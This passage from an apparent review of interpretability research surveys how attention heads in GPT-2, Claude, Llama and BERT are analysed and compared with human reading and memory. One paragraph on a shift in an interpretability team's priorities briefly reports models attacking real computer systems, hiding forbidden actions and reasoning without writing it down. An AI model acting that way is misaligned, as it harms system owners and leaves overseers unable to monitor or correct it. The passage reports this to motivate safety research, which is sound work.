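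The head's behavior was much less orderly on ordinary text. Some of the texts that activated it had nothing to do with places. In others, it attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers would have had to study many of the texts closely just to tell whether they fit the pattern. They conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

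One of the most puzzling examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 87 percent of its attention to the word "a" in the phrase "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues traced this to two steps:

1. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned before, and adds Zambian features to the vector at "a".
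2. At "Ivory", the later head pairs an Ivory Coast feature in its query with a Zambian feature in the key at "a", which raises the score.

The word "a" matters here only because an earlier head had put information about Zambia there. The poetry head similarly attended to a line break that carried the sound of the word before it, but a line break has an obvious connection with the end of a line. Here, the attention pattern would show only a country's name attending to the article "a".

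The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Zambia and its capital suppress the attention, as the explanation predicts. But the median for the other countries is less than a third of the figure for Ivory Coast, so being a different country from Zambia explains only part of the original 0.87. The head also attends *from* the item that doesn't belong, which reverses the roles in the city sentences.

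### GPT-2's heads and the word "and"

These four cases are too few to show how common polysemantic heads are. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer, so that each feature's direction consists of one stretch of numbers per head. The length of a stretch indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

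share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

For each head, they looked at the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and they estimate that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different things. In one check that didn't use the autoencoder, a single head mattered more than any other in its layer both for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for continuing the random characters in web addresses.

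The estimate depends on how broadly one defines a job. The answer-selection head uses unrelated features in different texts, so someone looking at ten of its features might well call it polysemantic, although Luger and colleagues lean toward calling it monosemantic. A head can also have rarer jobs that do not appear among its top ten features. These errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

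Features can also reveal differences between heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer. One had features for continuing a sequence after at least two matching tokens, and the other mostly required only one. Kissane and colleagues replaced all but one of the matching tokens in texts with longer matches. The first head's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

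Their most interesting result revises a well-known account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave the milk to". Wang and colleagues had described three stages that lead to the answer "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated and send a "positional signal" about its first occurrence. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where they make a third group attend less to "John". The third group then attends to "Mary" and copies it. It remained unclear what the positional signal consisted of.

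Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time from the layer with the two induction heads. Three of them clearly affected the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". All three were active at repeated names and indicated whether the name had first stood before or after "and". To test this without relying on the autoencoder, the researchers replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain induction heads with outputs from altered sentences:

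| Change in the sentence that supplied the outputs | Preference preserved |
|---|---|
| Other names, and extra text before and between them | 93% |
| "alongside" in place of "and" | 43% |

Here 0 percent is the result of removing the outputs. Changing almost everything except the order around "and" did little harm, but changing "and" itself did a lot. The signal is therefore neither a count of positions in the text nor simply whether a name came first or second. The 43 percent that survived suggests the heads also pass on something that doesn't depend on "and", perhaps just that the name is a repeat.

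Wang and colleagues' description had fitted the evidence because the test sentences always joined the two names with "and", so the first name was always the name before "and". The revised description still comes from one type of sentence, and many texts introduce two people without joining their names.

### Labels that only seem to fit

An interpretability illusion occurs when a component seems to have a clear meaning on the texts researchers examine but not on others. For example, people interpreted the direction in BERT differently depending on the collection of texts. The labels "answer selection" and "line width" were milder cases. Both described something real, and researchers had no reason to doubt them on the original prompts.

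Using language models to write the labels makes it possible to cover every head, but also makes it easier to see meaning that isn't there. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method to label directions in every head of Llama 3.2 1B. They scored each label by whether it predicted which texts would activate the direction. Many labels scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.143. Cho and colleagues warn against concluding that the directions are meaningful, because other studies found that the same procedure produces plausible labels for random features.

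Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. Labels for random directions are a fairer one, much as an untrained network is in the dead-salmon argument. Even a label that beats this baseline may describe only the texts on which its direction is most active. Interventions provide separate evidence, and Cho and colleagues also carried out some.

### Ways to split a head

If heads are often the wrong unit, researchers need a way to divide them into parts that can each have a label. One approach uses the head's own matrices. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix that combines queries and keys into pairs of directions, ordered by strength, which turns the attention score into a sum:

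sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₘ λₘ (xᵢ · uₘ)(xⱼ · wₘ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's vectors at the two positions, and λₘ is the strength of the pair uₘ and wₘ. A pair raises the score when the attending position contains one direction and the attended position contains the other. Cho and colleagues labelled the three strongest directions of each type in every head. In one head, they labelled a query direction as words related to festivals and the matching key direction as holidays and seasonal events. The head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" and passed on information about Halloween. Setting the strength of that pair to zero damaged this attention.

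Calling it a "Halloween head" would still be a mistake, because it also has directions related to locating positions. In other heads, the labels for many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that some of these directions are too abstract for labels based on particular words, but the directions could also have no single meaning.

Singular directions are always at right angles to each other, and it is not obvious that a model's features should line up with them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when they do. In a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, they trained a head to attend when one feature was present in the query position and another in the key position. The strongest singular pair lined up with those two features. They also proved a formula for this case:

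u ∝ Σₓ⁻¹ x

The left side is the query-side singular direction, and x is the query-side feature that the head responds to. The matrix Σₓ describes how the query-side features are spread out. If they are spread evenly, Σₓ has no effect and the singular direction is exactly the feature. If many features cluster in some directions, the singular direction tilts away from the feature, so that the head doesn't respond to the others.

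Alignment also held for 20 pairs at once, partly because training moved the important features to right angles with one another. If alignment holds, a few singular pairs should account for much of an attention score. Franco and colleagues then tested this prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia, and the results were consistent with it. These results support using the method for more than its mathematical convenience, but they don't guarantee that any given direction is a feature.

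Lee and colleagues instead start with a category or relation that the researcher has chosen. Besides the fruits and animals, they studied prompts that put nine items in lettered boxes, followed by a question about which box contained, say, the jam. In some heads, the attention score that picked out the right box had two parts. One depended on the item's place in the list and took up two or three dimensions. The other depended on the item itself and took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

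The method needs no autoencoder and shows how much of each score remains unexplained. In one example, it showed that the position part gave some support to a wrong box, a small error that would be easy to miss in the final attention weights. But nobody would have used it to look for years that stop at 1986.

Autoencoders on attention outputs, like those of Kissane and colleagues, don't require a list of categories. About 80 percent of the features they sampled in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable. But these features describe what a layer passes on, not why it attended where it did. They also split broad abilities into tiny pieces. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the type "'board' comes next because it followed this token before", each for a different token. Luger and colleagues argue that such copying may be better understood as a single behaviour that needs many output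 directions. The answer-selection head could be another example.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn directly why a head attends where it does, by training pairs of query and key features to reproduce its attention pattern. About a thousand features that carried out induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. Some were readable and surprisingly specific, such as one for induction on surnames. But the reconstructed patterns were not accurate enough, and the researchers suspect that features with only one query direction and one key direction cannot reproduce attention accurately.

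Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the method of analysis. They continue training it with a gate on every link between two positions:

zᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is 0 or 1

The training penalises open gates as long as the model still predicts text about as well as a set target. Only 0.22 percent of the links stayed open in GPT-2, and 0.44 percent in OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters. Average prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Closing every gate at a position also lets a head contribute nothing there, which an ordinary head can do only with something like an attention sink. Some of the closed links may therefore have carried very little before they were closed.

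The remaining mechanisms were much smaller. The researchers needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, and 9 in the sparse version. Across four tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

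These explanations are simpler, but they describe a different model from the original. Training with gates may reveal links that the original relied on, or it may move a job that many heads shared into a few. Voita and colleagues saw something similar when translation heads took over grammatical roles as other heads disappeared. Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganising its connections, so the nine copying heads may not have done the same work before this training.

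The methods differ in what they can answer:

| Method | Explains where a head attends | Finds categories nobody chose | Leaves the model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | partly | no | yes |
| Singular directions | partly | yes | yes |
| Attention-output autoencoders | no | yes | yes |
| Sparse post-training | indirectly, by leaving fewer links | yes | no |

Singular directions would be a useful check on contrastive covariance for the vowel head, because they could show that the head really pairs some other group of letters. No method yet describes heads like the one that attends to foreign cities in a way that holds across ordinary text.

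### Anthropic's change of direction

The team that studied Claude has since stopped making a complete account of how networks work its main goal. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies that describe models at other levels of detail.

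Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. The explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

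These needs don't always require a full description of a head. A feature that reliably indicates deception could be useful even if nobody knew which heads produced it. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

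In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He says architectural flaws and weak tools made the neurons of one much-studied image model look like arbitrary mixtures. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of feed-forward neurons, likewise reports that they are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely.

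If they are right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder. Attention heads would still be harder to study, because a neuron adds a single vector and a head can add many. The line-width head would still perform three functions, and the features at "a" would still come from another word.

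## Comparison with human readers, listeners and brains

An attention head might work unlike anything in people, even if researchers understood it completely. Researchers have compared attention with the way readers connect a verb to its subject, induction heads with the way people recall lists of words, and the outputs of individual heads with brain activity. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for Karpathy's vowel example, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether people treat vowels and consonants as different kinds of thing.

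### Vowels and consonants in people

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Separable processing of consonants and vowels* (Caramazza, Chialant and colleagues, 2000), a study of how two Italian speakers with brain damage pronounced words. The Harvard Gazette's article on the study, *Sounding Your Os and Rs* (2000), calls them Alicia and Irena. After a stroke, Alicia got vowels wrong three times as often as consonants, while Irena had the opposite problem. When trying to say "leggere" ("to read"), Alicia might say "loggiare" and Irena "seppere".

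Vowels and consonants also differ in sonority, roughly how open the mouth and throat are, so the patients might have had trouble with a range of sonority instead of a category. If so, Irena should have done better on relatively sonorous consonants like "b" than on less sonorous ones like "p", and Alicia should have done worse on the more sonorous ones. Neither patient showed the predicted difference, and Caramazza and colleagues concluded that the brain processes vowels and consonants by distinct mechanisms.

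A stroke is a kind of ablation and can mislead in similar ways. *The differential time course for consonant and vowel processing in Arabic* (Boudelaa, 2015) describes a reply by Monaghan and Shillcock, who argued that a computer model could produce both patterns of error without representing vowels and consonants separately. The model's parts processed smaller features of sounds, and damage to different parts produced the two patterns.

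In 2003, Nespor, Peña and Mehler proposed that consonants matter most for telling words apart, and vowels for grammar and rhythm. Arabic vocabulary roughly follows this division. In "katam", the consonants k-t-m carry the general meaning of hiding, and the vowel pattern "-a-a-" adds the past tense. Boudelaa played the beginnings of Arabic words to listeners and then showed them a written word to recognise. Hearing part of the word's consonant root helped them, but hearing part of its vowel pattern did not.

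The link between consonants and word identity is widespread. *How consonants and vowels shape spoken-language recognition* (Nazzi and Cutler, 2019) reviews evidence for it from adults in 13 languages from seven families. The link does not seem to be innate, because it emerges during infancy in some languages and perhaps not in others. *English-learning one- to two-year-olds do not show a consonant bias* reports a case where it was missing.

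If people learn the difference between consonants and vowels, they may learn it from the same regularities as a language model does. French speakers had picked up patterns among the consonants of an invented language but not among its vowels, and Keidel and colleagues argued that the distribution of sounds in French could have taught them to rely on consonants. A category can therefore be real for people and also come from useful statistics.

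### Whether a human vowel ever "looks for" a consonant

For Karpathy's story to have a human counterpart, readers or listeners would have to do more than distinguish vowels from consonants. When they reach a vowel, they would have to draw on earlier consonants more than they do when they reach a consonant, and they would have to do this for consonants in general.

Spelling offers the closest comparison. English speakers usually write the vowel of "pond" with an "o", but after a "w" they write it with an "a", as in "wand", an example from Treiman and Kessler's study of children, *Spelling as statistical learning*. A companion study by Treiman, Kessler and Bick, *Context sensitivity in the spelling of English vowels*, found that the consonants before and after a vowel both influenced how adults spelled it in made-up words. Neighboring consonants also affect reading. In *Pronouncing novel graphemes*,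 Bernstein and Treiman taught children and students a made-up word with an unfamiliar vowel spelling, such as "zuop", pronounced "zoop". The participants applied the new pronunciation to other made-up words more often when those words also shared a consonant with the first.

In these experiments, a vowel depends on a particular earlier consonant. A speller who knows how "w" affects the next vowel has learned something like a single entry in the table of letter pairs, so the result can be explained without the category "consonant".

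Holt, Lotto and Kluender (2000) found that people label the same ambiguous vowel differently depending on whether the sounds around it imitate "d" or "b". Plain tones at matching frequencies also had this effect, even though they are not consonants. The raw sound may therefore be enough to explain the influence, as with the speech models that linked "s" to "z".

There is better evidence that people connect sounds within a class. Boudelaa describes an experiment by Toro and colleagues in which Italian speakers heard invented words such as "badeka" and "bedake", whose first and third vowels are the same. They then preferred new words with the same pattern, such as "biduki", even though they had never heard those vowels together. They did not learn comparable patterns among consonants. To notice the pattern in "biduki", a listener has to compare the first and last vowels across the consonants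 in between. Listeners can also learn which consonants go together across an intervening vowel, according to research that *The Role of Phonological Factors in the Processing of Polish Phonotactics* cites.

So a letter model that imitated people would more plausibly have a head that attends from vowels to earlier vowels. Such a head would help the model predict Turkish, which has vowel harmony. The poetry head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to match one "ee" sound with another, already does something similar.

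### How a verb calls up its subject

Cue-based retrieval, a mechanism proposed in theories of reading, resembles attention much more closely. Timkey and Linzen (2023) explain it in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*. People can keep only one to three items in focus at once, so when they reach a verb they often have to retrieve its subject from memory. The verb supplies cues, such as "subject" and "plural". The reader compares these cues with the features of every item in memory at the same time and retrieves the best match.

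The theory predicts a particular kind of mistake. Readers slow down at "are" in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", because the verb doesn't agree with "key". They slow down less in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is just as ungrammatical. Psychologists call this agreement attraction. The cues at "are" explain it:

| Noun in memory | Subject? | Plural? | Cues matched |
|---|---|---|---|
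| key | yes | no | 1 |
| cabinet | no | no | 0 |
| cabinets | no | yes | 1 |

In the sentence with "cabinets", two nouns match equally well. If the reader retrieves the wrong one, the verb seems to agree, so the reader misses the error and spends no time working out what went wrong.

The cues resemble a query, the stored features resemble keys, and the degree of match resembles an attention score. Suppose a head adds 2 to a noun's score for each cue it matches. In the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table", "key" matches the subject cue and "cabinets" matches the plural cue, so each gets 50 percent of the attention that the two nouns receive. If "cabinet" replaces "cabinets", it matches neither cue, and "key" gets 88 percent. In the grammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets is on the table", "key" matches both cues and gets 98 percent, so the plural noun hardly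 interferes.

Even in this simple case, the reader in the theory retrieves only one of the two nouns, while the attention head passes on a mixture of both.

### Interference in GPT-2

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 shows the same interference. They first measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. In ungrammatical sentences, surprisal at the verb was lower when a noun other than the subject matched the verb in number. People also read the verb faster in such sentences. The same held for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

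They also identified a few heads whose attention tended to link verbs with their subjects, or reflexive pronouns with the nouns they refer to. To measure interference, they used the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

In the example above, the entropy over the two nouns rises from 0.37 with "cabinet" to 0.69 with "cabinets". In GPT-2, the attention pattern of a head that specialised in syntax was consistent with interference.

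The result is interesting because GPT-2 learned whatever cues it uses by predicting the next word, whereas psychologists usually choose features such as "subject" and "plural" by hand. But Ryu and Lewis had to select suitable heads from GPT-2's 144, and different heads can give different results. Timkey and Linzen later tested some of the same heads on sentences in which a noun could interfere through its number or its meaning. One head showed interference only from number and another only from meaning, while people show both.

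*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) extends the approach to several languages, measuring attention from the verb to each noun in models like BERT. Because such models also attend to later words, their attention at the verb may reflect information that a reader doesn't have yet.

### A model with a single attention head

The number of heads also conflicts with the theory of cue-based retrieval, which allows only one or two retrievals per word. If every head in GPT-2 small performs one, the model makes 144 per word. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a language model with a single head. A simple recurrent network carries information from word to word, and at each word the head retrieves a mixture of what the model stored at earlier words. They chose a network that retains little information over long distances so that the model would depend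 on its head.

They trained 15 copies on about 103 million words from Wikipedia. Ten of the copies also learned to label the grammatical role of each word. In about 17,000 examples from ordinary text, the head attended to the verb's subject much more often than chance, and even more often in those ten copies.

The main test used sentences from an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg. People memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence, and judged whether the verb could come next. These are some of the combinations, none of which is acceptable:

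| Beginning | Verb | Why "drawer" doesn't fit | How the other noun fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer with the handle really | open | number | it doesn't |
| The drawer with the handles really | open | number | it is plural |
| The drawer with the handle really | cuts | meaning | it doesn't |
| The drawer with the knife really | cuts | meaning | it can cut |
| The drawer with the knives really | cut | both | it is plural and can cut |

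People accepted the verb more often when the other noun fitted it better. To predict their judgements, Timkey and Linzen assumed that people reject the verb when they retrieve the true subject, and used the subject's share of the attention as the chance of that happening:

share = a(verb, subject) / (a(verb, subject) + a(verb, other noun))

Nouns that matched the verb in number drew attention away from the subject, and so did nouns that matched it in meaning. When a noun matched in both ways, the two effects added up, as they did in people. A single learned retrieval mechanism can therefore produce both kinds of interference, as the theory requires, although neither of the two GPT-2 heads did so.

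The match in effect sizes was less convincing. Without an interfering noun, people correctly rejected the verb 75 to 90 percent of the time, but the subject received only 53 to 56 percent of the attention. The model also showed more interference from number than from meaning, while people showed no difference between the two. Surprisal matched people better on this point, so retrieval may not fully explain the interference, even in the model.

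What the head matches is also still unknown. Timkey and Linzen acknowledge that the model may not have learned anything corresponding to the cues "subject" or "plural". QK attribution could show whether it has.

### Similar errors with different causes

Psychologists disagree about whether attraction comes from retrieval. *Similarity-based Interference and Faulty Encoding Accounts of Sentence Processing* (Laurinavichyute, 2021) compares that explanation with accounts in which the error happens earlier, when the reader stores the phrase. In these accounts, "cabinets" can lead the reader to store "the key to the cabinets" as plural, so the reader later retrieves the right phrase with the wrong number.

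This matters for the comparison with GPT-2, where later words can't change the vector at "key". A faulty record of the phrase could still form at "cabinets", since that position can attend to "key". Attention from the verb to "cabinets" could then mean that the model retrieved either the wrong noun or a summary of the right phrase, and the attention weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read grammatical links from the vectors of three language models, and they call the resemblance between the probes' errors and people's superficial. Like people, the probes made more mistakes when another noun matched the subject in number and when the verb was ungrammatical. But they also failed on simple sentences with a single phrase between subject and verb, where they often linked the verb to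 both nouns. They failed mainly because they tended to link words that were near each other, and three extra words between subject and verb lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probes' training may partly explain this tendency, since most of the links they learned from were between neighbouring words.

Tung and Brennan (2022), in *Transformer language models partly predict retrieval interference effects*, found another difference between people and language models. They studied Mandarin sentences that leave out a noun, which people have to recover from earlier in the sentence. In electrical recordings from the scalp, the amount of interference depended on how predictable the missing noun was, but GPT-2's surprisal did not reproduce this pattern.

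### Reading times and perfect memory

Researchers can record how long people look at each word of an ordinary text, rather than specially written sentences, and test whether a measure taken from a model helps predict those times. In 2022, Oh and Schuler reported that measures based on GPT-2's attention patterns, including entropy, helped predict reading times even after accounting for the model's surprisal. Attention therefore contains some information about reading difficulty that the probability of the next word does not.

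Attention may predict reading times even if readers don't retrieve words as the model does, because attention probably spreads out more in long or complicated sentences, where people slow down for many reasons. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictors of reading times are models whose predictions resemble those based on counts of short word sequences. If so, people and models could agree on most words because both are sensitive to which words commonly occur together, and very little of the agreement would depend on how either retrieves a distant subject.

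Although larger language models are better at predicting text, they predict human reading times less accurately. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…* (2022) tries to explain this. Differences in memory may be part of the reason. A standard transformer stores the keys and values for earlier tokens unchanged, whereas a reader who is a page into an article no longer remembers the exact wording of its first sentence.

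If this objection is right and perfect access to earlier text makes models less like people, restricting that access should improve their fit to human data. Timkey and Linzen cite a 2022 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues that found this improvement when it limited how much context a model could use. Which limits work best is still an open question, and *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) addresses it by comparing different constraints on attention. A better fit supports the idea that human memory has such limits, though many kinds of memory could share them.

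### Predicting brain activity from single heads

In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) compared attention heads directly with brain regions. They used brain scans of 63 people listening to stories. For each word, they recorded the output of BERT's 144 heads, a total of 9,216 numbers. They then trained a statistical model to predict each brain region's activity from these numbers, and tested it on parts of the stories not used in training.

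Together, the heads' outputs predicted brain activity about as well as BERT's full internal vectors did. In most language regions, they predicted it better than lists of parts of speech and grammatical relations. For single relations too, such as direct objects, the head that best identified the relation generally predicted activity better than a record of where the relation occurred. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a head's output reflects the words involved as well as the relation between them.

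The researchers then compared how heavily the predictions for each region relied on each head. Two broad patterns accounted for nearly all the differences between regions, and one of them was related to how far back a head attends on average. Heads that look back further mattered more for regions at the front of the brain and in the left anterior temporal lobe, which other research had linked to understanding longer stretches of a story. As a control, Kumar and colleagues shuffled the outputs between heads in the same layer:

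| | Actual heads | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between regions explained by two patterns | 92% | 17% |
| Strongest correlation with look-back distance | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Strongest correlation with layer | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The 92 percent describes how the predictions use the heads. It does not mean that the heads explain 92 percent of brain activity.

Shuffling shows that the division into heads matters, but the link with look-back distance could still have a simple cause. A head that attends far back averages over many words, so its output probably changes slowly. If activity in some brain regions also changes slowly, such a head would predict that activity well regardless of what information the head retrieves. Kumar and colleagues could test this by replacing the heads with running averages of word vectors over different lengths of text.

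The results for grammar were more mixed. In some regions, heads that contained more information about a grammatical relation also tended to predict brain activity better. This link was clearest in the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, and it disappeared in a BERT with random weights, so it depends on training on text. But in the main part of Broca's area, which researchers have long associated with grammar, the link held for only one of the 12 relations tested. With GPT-2, the link was stronger there but varied less between regions.

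Kumar and colleagues say that heads are not mechanistic models of the brain, and report no one-to-one match between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas. Their method could hardly have shown a shared mechanism, because the outputs of two systems can predict each other even when the systems compute the same thing in different ways. Still, *Making sense of transformer success* points out that nothing specific in the transformer was modelled on how the brain processes language, so the similarities are not there by design.

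### Induction heads and the recall of word lists

When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, they tend to follow each word with one that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) found the same bias in induction heads. On repeated random tokens, the heads' attention scores were highest for the token right after the current token's earlier occurrence, and nearby tokens also scored higher than distant ones.

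They explain the resemblance with an influential theory of human recall, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model. It assumes that each word becomes linked to a mental context that changes gradually:

tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β cᵢ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, cᵢ is what that word contributes, and β sets how fast the context changes. ρ keeps the length of the context at 1. If β is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, the latest word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the one before it 0.50 and the one before that 0.36. Words that were close together in the list therefore have similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues its neighbours. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and recall follows the list exactly.

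An induction head that works with positions goes through similar steps:

| Induction circuit | Theory of human recall |
|---|---|
| An early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token | The current word brings back its earlier context |
| It passes on that token's position | The context becomes the cue |
| A later head attends to the next position | The cue brings back words with similar contexts |

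To measure the similarity, Ji-An and colleagues fitted the theory to the attention scores of heads in 12 models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable values. The fitted values of β were in the same range as those from human experiments. In most models, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted the theory harmed the use of earlier text more than removing random heads did.

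The fit is good, but a bell curve is a weak alternative to compare it with, because it can be narrow enough to match the sharp peak of an induction head or wide enough to match the raised scores of nearby tokens, but not both. A stronger alternative would be an ordinary induction head with slightly blurred positions. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, a head that searches for one of them will also give some score to the others, even without a gradually changing context. The comparison also uses scores from before the softmax, which can turn a moderate lead into nearly all of the attention. In the strongest induction head of GPT-2 small, most of the attention did go to the single correct token.

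Ji-An and colleagues explain that the bias is useful to people because memory is unreliable. If someone fails to recall the next word, the context can still lead to a later one. This reason doesn't apply to a transformer, whose record of the list is intact, which leaves the question of why it has the bias. The copying experiments showed that an ordinary model can repeat random tokens very accurately, which few people could do after reading a long random sequence once. Vaidya, Turek and Huth likewise reported in 2023 that people and language models diverge when they predict repeating text.

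Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that removing whole heads can't show whether the humanlike bias itself matters. Changing only the attention weights would be a better test. A researcher could keep each head's attention to the token after the match, but move the small amount of attention on that token's neighbours to an attention sink. If the model then predicted ordinary text as well as before, the part of the pattern that most resembles human recall would not be helping it make those predictions.
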